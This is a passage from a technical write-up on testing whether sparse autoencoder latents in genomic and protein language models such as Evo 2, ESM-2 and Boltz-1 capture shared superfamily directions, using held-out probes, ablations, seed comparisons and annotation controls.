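Which lineages get their own latents also depends on the DNA used to train the SAE. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) examined this using 55 human genomic concepts, with Evo 2 as its main example. Latents were more interpretable than the model's raw activations for 42 of the concepts, and 26 had an F1 above 0.7. Training the SAE on a mix of species, or on longer sequences, improved the recovery of human concepts, and evolutionary proximity also affected it.

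DNA from other species helps an SAE find human concepts, possibly because the parts of an activation that are specific to humans can't be identified from human DNA alone. Suppose every human activation contains a direction $h$. In a dictionary trained only on human DNA, $h$ never varies, so the decoder's constant term can supply it and no latent needs to represent it. Once other species are included, $h$ varies, and the SAE has to account for it separately. It can learn one latent for human DNA and another for exons in general, or merge them into a latent for human exons.

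The improvement for human concepts doesn't show whether the latents are specific to humans, because a latent for human exons would score as well on human DNA as a general exon latent. Testing the same latents on other species would distinguish the two, as with the coding latent that also responds to *E. coli* genes. The family-specific latents in protein models raise a similar question, since their number may depend on which families were common in the training data.

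The published Evo 2 dictionary has a particularly uneven sample. Its eukaryotic half comes from only 16 species and its prokaryotic half from 2,752 genomes, so each eukaryotic species supplied about 31 million activations on average, and each prokaryotic genome about 180,000. By the earlier formula $p\,a^2$, a latent for one bacterial species would have to activate about 13 times as strongly as a latent for one eukaryote to reduce the average error equally. The SAE is thus far more likely to have a latent for fruit flies than for any single bacterium, even if Evo 2 represents both equally clearly.

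Sampling only a few species can also make a continuous surface look like a set of separate categories. The fruit fly is the only insect among the 16 species, and the nematode *C. elegans* is the only other invertebrate animal. A latent that covers a wide patch of the surface around the fruit fly would be active on only one species in the training data, so it would look like a fruit fly latent. Its activity on beetles, bees and spiders would show how far the patch extends.

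## Telling a split concept from a distributed one

The number of latents for a lineage or a protein family depends on the SAE's training data, width and L0, so counting latents can't show whether the model has a direction common to the whole category. Researchers have to look for that direction in the model's own activations first, then check how the SAE represents it.

The superfamily with three subfamilies, which contain 50%, 30% and 20% of its members, illustrates the procedure. Suppose one model has a shared direction, so a member of subfamily $i$ has the activation $s + c_i$, and the dictionary has split the superfamily into three merged latents. In another model, the superfamily is a distributed concept, and a member of subfamily $i$ has the activation $u_i$, where $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Both dictionaries have one latent per subfamily and reconstruct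 every member exactly. Assume the activations of all other proteins are perpendicular to those of the superfamily's members.

### A perfect probe without a shared direction

In the distributed model, a linear probe can sum the three subfamily directions, just as a guided latent can. The probe $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ gives 1 on every member and 0 on every other protein, so its F1 is 1, the same as in the model with a shared direction. Testing on a random held-out fifth of the proteins gives the same result, because the test proteins come from the same three subfamilies as the training proteins. A high F1 on such a split shows that the activations contain enough information to recognise each subfamily, but not that the subfamilies have anything in common.

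### Leaving out one subfamily

The remedy is to train the probe on two subfamilies, then test it on the third and on proteins from outside the superfamily that it did not see in training. The training data must not include the third subfamily, even as negative examples. For a protein model, each example can be the average of the residue vectors over the region that belongs to the superfamily.

Probe training usually favours small weights. In the model with a shared direction, the smallest weights that give an output of 1 on both training subfamilies are

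$$w = \tfrac{2}{3}\,s + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(c_1 + c_2)$$

On the third subfamily, the probe outputs $w \cdot (s + c_3) = 2/3$. Proteins outside the superfamily still get 0, so the probe ranks every member of this unfamiliar subfamily above them. In the distributed model, the probe is $u_1 + u_2$, and it outputs 0 on both the third subfamily and unrelated proteins.

Leaving out each subfamily in turn also shows whether only some of them share a direction:

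| Which subfamilies share a direction | Output when 1 is left out | When 2 is left out | When 3 is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Only 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row could describe a PA clan in which the cellular proteases have a common direction that their viral relatives lack.

If the probe fails on the subfamily left out, the shared direction may be missing or just weak. Suppose the subfamily component is $b$ times as long as the shared one, and the probe trains on $n$ subfamilies. Its output on the one left out is then

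$$\frac{n}{n + b^2}$$

| Subfamilies in training | $b = 1$ | $b = 2$ | $b = 8$ | No shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0 |

With two training subfamilies and $b = 8$, the output is 0.03, which noise in real activations could easily hide. A fixed cutoff of 0.5 would miss the shared direction in about half of the nine cases where it exists. It is better to measure how well the probe ranks the unfamiliar members above outsiders, and to test superfamilies with many families before those with few.

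The result also needs a baseline, which the false superfamilies suggested as a control for guided latents can provide. *HiPACE* used a similar control on noun categories from WordNet, a database of English words. It compared the decoder directions for a category with those for its members, then repeated the comparison 500 times with members of other categories in their place. The two main correlations each had a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 draws, but another statistic was not significantly better than chance (p = 0.108). *HiPACE* settled on these statistics using one set of categories before scoring the rest. Protein researchers could similarly choose the layer and probe settings using some superfamilies and keep them unchanged for others.

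Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoSAE*, ran a related test on animal names. They trained a stack of three SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with a reserved latent for each of 18 animals, six classes such as mammals, and two broader groups. They tested the SAEs on 24 animals for which the SAEs had no labels. The most active reserved latent matched the animal's class for 63.9% of questions and its broader group for 76.1%. Latents chosen from unsupervised SAEs matched for 26.0% and 56.8%, and guessing would give about 17% and 50%.

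The result suggests that the activations for animals of one class share something that extends to unfamiliar animals. But Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-2 on questions about which animal belongs to which group, which may have created the shared directions. They also left out single animals rather than whole branches of the taxonomy, so an unfamiliar beetle could be recognised by its resemblance to a familiar honeybee.

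### Angles between the subfamily latents

If the probe transfers, the decoder directions can show whether the subfamily latents contain the shared direction. Merged latents point along $(s + c_i)/\sqrt{2}$, so any two have a cosine similarity of 0.5. In the distributed model, the latents point along $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, and their cosine similarity is 0.

This check needs to be read together with the probe result, because a similarity of 0 also occurs in a faithful dictionary. In such a dictionary, each subfamily latent points only along its own direction ($c_1$, $c_2$ or $c_3$), and a separate latent supplies $s$.

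When the subfamily component is eight times as long as the shared one, the similarity of about 0.015 is too small to notice in a single pair, but averaging over many pairs can reveal it. Twelve family latents form 66 pairs. If chance overlaps in ESM C's 2,560 dimensions vary by about 0.02 around zero, their average over 66 pairs varies by only about 0.0024, so an average of 0.015 would stand out clearly. Three latents form only three pairs, too few for averaging to reveal the similarity.

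Latents for unrelated proteins may also have similar directions, for example because they all include a component for "folded protein". The comparison should therefore use latents for families from different superfamilies, not random vectors.

### Recall within each subfamily

The next step is to find the best single latent for the superfamily and measure its recall separately in each subfamily. An overall recall of 0.8 could mean the latent misses a fifth of every subfamily, perhaps because the activation threshold is too high. It could also mean the latent covers two subfamilies completely and misses all of the third, as it would if a merged latent had absorbed the superfamily direction there.

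Together, the three measurements separate the possibilities in the example:

| State of the concept | Probe output on subfamily 3, left out of training | Similarity between subfamily latents | Recall of the best latent in subfamilies 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful dictionary | 0.67 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Absorbed in subfamily 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Split into three | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
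| Distributed in the model | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

A similarity of 0.71 between the superfamily latent and the latent that fills its gap is a sign of absorption. On real data, first counting how often two latents activate in the same domain helps exclude latents for different parts of a protein.

Establishing absorption requires both a gap in recall and another latent that supplies the missing direction. In the version of their measure without ablation, Chanin and colleagues would count a latent as absorbing if it supplies more than a chosen share of the probe direction in the model's activation.

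With an ordinary probe, this criterion can count cases of absorption for a concept that the model doesn't have. Suppose the subfamilies in the distributed model contain 60%, 36% and 4% of the members. The smallest subfamily's latent adds too little to the F1 to count as a split. The probe $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ still classifies that subfamily's members correctly, and the latent supplies all of the probe's direction on them, so they count as absorbed. A probe trained without the smallest subfamily avoids this error because its output on those members is 0, so it doesn't classify them correctly and the calculation excludes them.

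Nobody appears to have published an absorption rate for protein or taxonomic labels. Among the closest studies, Peng and colleagues scored single latents on taxonomic ranks by F1. Setlur and colleagues mention absorption as a reason for newer SAE designs but used a basic ReLU SAE on ESM-2. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* uses activations to measure both hard and soft absorption, but in image models and without biological labels.

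Guo and colleagues do report how widely each animal category is spread over latents. They take the share $\rho_j$ of a category's average activation that falls on latent $j$ and calculate an effective number of latents:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j \rho_j \log \rho_j\Big)$$

In the unsupervised SAEs, this number averaged 645 for single animals, 416 for classes and 347 for the two broader groups. If the dictionary had merely divided each class among its animals, a class should need more latents than a single animal. Classes needed fewer, although each level has its own SAE, so the counts aren't strictly comparable. The counts also include latents for everything else in a question, such as whether it concerns lifespan or diet. So although the count for "mammal" is in the hundreds, the concept has not been split into that many pieces.

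### Ablation in a model that cannot spell

The pair of ablations that Chanin and colleagues ran on the latent for "short" can also show whether the model uses the shared direction that a merged latent supplies. Let $p$ be the probe trained without subfamily 3, scaled to unit length, $d$ the decoder direction of that subfamily's latent, and $d'$ the part of $d$ perpendicular to $p$. Zeroing $d$ removes both $s$ and $c_3$ from the activation. Zeroing only $d'$ leaves part of $s$ in place, so any effect that depends on the shared direction should shrink. In the distributed model, $d \cdot p = 0$, so $d'$ equals $d$ and the two ablations have identical effects. Because $p$ is only an estimate of $s$, the subtraction preserves $n/(n + b^2)$ of the latent's $s$ component, or two thirds in the example. Training the probe on more subfamilies increases this share.

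The difficulty is that ESM-2 does not output superfamily names. The substitute proposed below is not a published test.

A masked protein model predicts hidden amino acids, so the output could be its predictions at positions that are conserved throughout the superfamily. A researcher would align the members, choose a set $J$ of such positions, and mask them. If $g_{j,a}$ is the model's raw score for amino acid $a$ at position $j$, and $a_j$ is the conserved amino acid there, the counterpart of the spelling score is

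$$m_J = \frac{1}{|J|} \sum_{j \in J} \Big( g_{j,a_j} - \frac{1}{19} \sum_{a \neq a_j} g_{j,a} \Big)$$

A second set of positions, conserved within subfamily 3 but different in the other subfamilies, would serve as a control. If the latent has merged the two concepts, removing its shared part should mainly lower the score at superfamily positions, and removing the rest should mainly lower the score at subfamily positions. In trypsin-like proteases, the catalytic serine is an obvious superfamily position, but the model may be able to predict it from the surrounding residues. The researcher should mask those residues too, or prefer conserved positions with variable neighbours.

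The ablation should cover every residue in the chain, including the masked ones, and keep the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Since a masked model makes its prediction at the masked residue itself, the test should also work in late layers, where the spelling test fails. The test could also use the map of which residues touch in the folded protein as its output. Setlur and colleagues note that masked protein models can recover these maps, and members of a superfamily usually share a fold even when their amino acids match at few positions.

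A failed ablation would be hard to interpret, as experiments on Boltz-1 show. This open-source program predicts protein structures in two stages. A "trunk" of 48 layers computes a vector for each residue and each pair of residues, and a diffusion module then places the atoms. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) found linear directions in the residue vectors for helix, strand and coil, the three basic forms of local structure. Adding the helix direction raised the share of residues in helices by 0.039 compared with a random direction of the same size, but removing it changed that share by at most 0.004.

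A separate check equalized the average vectors for helix, strand and coil within each protein. Linear probes then performed at chance, but quadratic classifiers could still partly recover the labels. Other directions may therefore carry the same information after an ablation, so finding no effect doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

The strand direction identified strands well (F1 = 0.78), yet adding it had no measurable effect on strand content at any of 13 layers. Jedryszek and colleagues suggest that strand pairing depends on the vectors for residue pairs, which they did not edit. Similarly, a superfamily direction could be readable in one part of a model while the computation relies on another part.

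### Repeats over width, L0 and seed

The probe tests the model, so it needs repeating only across layers and superfamilies. The other steps depend on the dictionary, and their results could change if it is retrained. Each combination of width and L0 in the grid suggested by the species-name experiments therefore needs at least three random seeds.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) confirms for first letters that absorption grows as both ReLU and TopK SAEs become wider and sparser. The best latent's recall for a split superfamily should therefore improve at a higher L0 or a smaller width, whereas no setting should produce a clean latent for the whole of a distributed superfamily.

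The narrowest dictionaries, where only one latent is available for the three subfamilies, are especially useful for this comparison. If the subfamilies share a direction, the best latent is a mixture that is active on all of them and leaves about 30% of their squared length unexplained. If they share none, as in the distributed model, the best latent covers only the largest subfamily and leaves 50% unexplained. The latent's recall therefore differs between the two models. This difference disappears when the subfamilies are equal in size, because in the distributed model a latent that mixes all three then does just as well as one that covers a single subfamily.

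Individual latents often fail to recur across SAEs trained from different seeds. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) compared SAEs that Jedryszek and colleagues had trained from three seeds on each of 21 trunk layers. They chose the best latent for each of 35 concepts in one SAE and looked for a match in the other two, requiring a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder.

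| Type of concept | Mean F1 of the best latent | Share found in all three SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Amino acid identity | 0.84 | 56% |
| Secondary structure | 0.67 | 16% |
| Swiss-Prot functional annotation | 0.21 | 15% |

A count of twelve latents for a superfamily might therefore hold for only one seed. But a latent should not be dismissed just because it doesn't recur in other seeds. Four latents for zinc-binding residues and one for a histidine in the catalytic motif of kinases had low stability across seeds, yet all five matched the expected annotations.

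The kinase latent was active on nine of the 23 occurrences of the motif. Subfamily labels could show whether the other 14 belong to particular kinases that have their own latents. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as active only above 60% of its maximum, so the kinase latent may have activated more weakly on some of the 14. The motif is also short and can occur by chance in proteins other than kinases.

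For a superfamily, choosing the best latent separately in each SAE and comparing its recall across subfamilies makes more sense than matching individual latents. If recall is low for the same subfamily in every seed, the cause is probably something about that subfamily in the model, such as its size or the strength of its own direction. If the latents divide the superfamily differently from seed to seed, relatedness may instead be continuous in the model, with different latents covering overlapping regions.

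Agreement between seeds does not guarantee a faithful dictionary either, because an SAE may make the same mistake in every run. In one comparison on GPT-2 Small with an L0 of about 32, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports consistency scores of 0.86 for ReLU SAEs, 0.79 for TopK and 0.69 for Matryoshka. On Gemma-2-2B, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption and Matryoshka SAEs the least.

### One latent against all latents in Boltz-1

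Jedryszek and colleagues also compared the best single latent with linear probes, and theirs are the clearest published figures on how much one latent can miss in a protein model. They trained TopK SAEs on 84,074 proteins. Each SAE has 2,048 latents, 256 of which are active on each residue. The labels came from DSSP, a program that assigns every residue to a helix, strand or coil based on the protein's structure.

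At the end of the trunk, a linear probe on the model's activations had an F1 of 0.85 for helices, and the best single latent had 0.73. For strands, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. A probe on all the latents recovered about 97% of the activation probe's score in the trunk and about 82% in the diffusion module. The true gap between the best single latent and the activation probe may be larger than these scores suggest, because Jedryszek and colleagues chose and scored the latent on the same proteins but tested the probes on held-out proteins.

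The 97% shows that the dictionary as a whole preserves the information. It says little about how the information is divided, because a linear probe can always use the decoder. For any probe direction $w$, the output on the SAE's reconstruction is

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

which is a weighted sum of the latents. A probe on all latents can therefore match any linear probe on the reconstruction, whether the concept is faithful, split, absorbed or distributed. The result mainly confirms that the reconstruction is good.

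The lower scores for single latents are consistent with splitting, particularly since Adams and colleagues found several kinds of helix latent in ESM-2. But a split latent should have high precision and low recall, and in most of the Boltz-1 comparisons the single units had higher recall than precision. This suggests that false positives were a larger problem than missed cases. However, recall was measured per domain, so a latent active on just one residue of every helix would get full recall, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

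Sparsity may also matter less here than in other dictionaries. With 256 latents available for a vector of 384 numbers, merging a parent with a child to save a latent brings little benefit. A narrower code could show a larger gap.

Jedryszek and colleagues released their activations and SAEs, so others can test for a shared helix direction by training a probe on buried helices, testing it on exposed ones, and measuring the best latent's recall on both. The published probes were trained on all kinds of helix, so their high scores don't establish that the kinds share a direction. Helices and strands are local shapes, whereas superfamilies are groups of related proteins, so the gaps found for helices and strands may not hold for superfamilies.

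Choosing a latent by F1 can also be misleading for steering. The best helix latent had an F1 of 0.72 on the proteins used to fit the steering directions, and adding its direction increased helix content by 0.029. The best coil latent had a similar F1 of 0.71, but adding its direction changed coil content by only 0.001, compared with 0.061 for the probe's direction.

### Relatives in both training and test data

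If near-copies of the same protein appear in training and test data, a probe can succeed by recognising the copies. Jedryszek and colleagues checked for this by aligning every pair of proteins across the train-test split. Only 18 of their 486 proteins (3.7%) shared more than 30% sequence identity with a protein on the other side.

Leaving out a whole subfamily removes most such pairs, but some may remain because two subfamilies can be very similar in sequence. If subfamilies 2 and 3 share 60% sequence identity, a successful transfer may only show that similar sequences have similar activations. A researcher should group proteins by sequence identity, keep each group entirely in either the training or the test set, and report transfer separately for close and distant relatives. It would also help to run a standard alignment search from the training subfamilies to the one left out, since transfer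 is more impressive where the search finds nothing.

### Large and small families

Large families can dominate both the probe and its score. In the example, a probe that recognises subfamilies 1 and 2 but misses subfamily 3 still has an overall recall of 0.8. Averaging recall over subfamilies gives 0.67, which makes the failure more visible, but only the recall for each subfamily shows which one the probe misses.

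Family size also affects what the probe learns. One simple probe points from the average non-member to the average member. With eleven equally large training families and $b = 1$, its output on the held-out family is 92% of its average output on training members. If one family supplies 90% of the members and the other ten supply 1% each, the figure drops to 55%, because the probe mostly points towards the large family. Giving every family the same total weight in training corrects this.

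Small families have the opposite problem. With thousands of latents to choose from, one will match a handful of proteins by chance. In the Boltz-1 study, a single latent sometimes scored higher on a rare concept than the held-out probe for this reason. Jedryszek and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by shifting the labels along the sequence and choosing the best latent again. For a subfamily, a researcher can choose the latent using half of the members and measure its recall on the other half.

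### Missing annotations

Databases leave many true cases unlabelled. Jedryszek and colleagues measured the effect by scoring probes on the same activations against both DSSP and Swiss-Prot, which records secondary structure only where experiments have established it. The F1 for helices was 0.85 against DSSP and 0.41 against Swiss-Prot, and for strands 0.83 and 0.33. About 90% of the apparent false positives for helices against Swiss-Prot were helices according to DSSP.

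Missing labels can make a faithful dictionary look split. If annotators have labelled only the largest of the three subfamilies, a perfect superfamily latent has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, while the latent for the labelled subfamily has an F1 of 1. A researcher would choose the narrow latent as the best match and conclude that the dictionary has no broad one.

Unlabelled members of subfamily 3 can also make a shared direction look absent. If they enter the probe's training data as negative examples, the probe learns to subtract $c_3$ and gives them an output of 0 even though they contain $s$. The subfamily therefore has to be left out of the training data completely, along with any unlabelled proteins that resemble it.

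### Common ancestry and common properties

Proteins with a common ancestor often have the same fold, similar lengths and similar proportions of amino acids. A probe that transfers from two subfamilies to a third may have found a direction for any of these properties rather than for membership in the larger group. For the PA clan, it could be detecting beta barrels or secreted proteins.

The negative examples determine which of these explanations can be ruled out. Superfamilies that share the fold but show no convincing evidence of common descent can test whether the probe detects only the fold, and subtilases can test whether it detects only the catalytic activity. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* used a language model to describe sets of tokens, and matched the tokens outside each set to those inside by length, frequency and whether they were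 English words. Proteins could similarly be matched by length and amino acid composition.

Tests on single residues also need to control for amino acid identity. Jedryszek and Crook asked a language model to pick the odd one out among protein segments, four of which activated the same latent. The model was right 34% of the time, and a simple rule based only on the highlighted amino acids was right 36% of the time. A test of a latent for the catalytic serine should therefore check whether it distinguishes that serine from other serines, rather than just from residues in general.

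Baselines can show how much the protein model contributes. A researcher could repeat the probe test on amino acid frequencies alone, and on the activations of an untrained network with the same architecture. If either probe transfers to the held-out subfamily as well as the probe on the trained model's activations does, the result is not evidence that the model learned a superfamily direction.

Even a transfer that passes these controls could come from continuous relatedness, since a probe trained on some relatives will usually give a fairly high output on others nearby. As with the Evo 2 latents, a gradual decline in output with evolutionary distance would suggest a continuous surface, while a sharp drop at the edge of the superfamily would suggest that the superfamily has its own direction. Where databases disagree about that edge, the position of the drop would also show which boundary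 the model's representation matches, if any.
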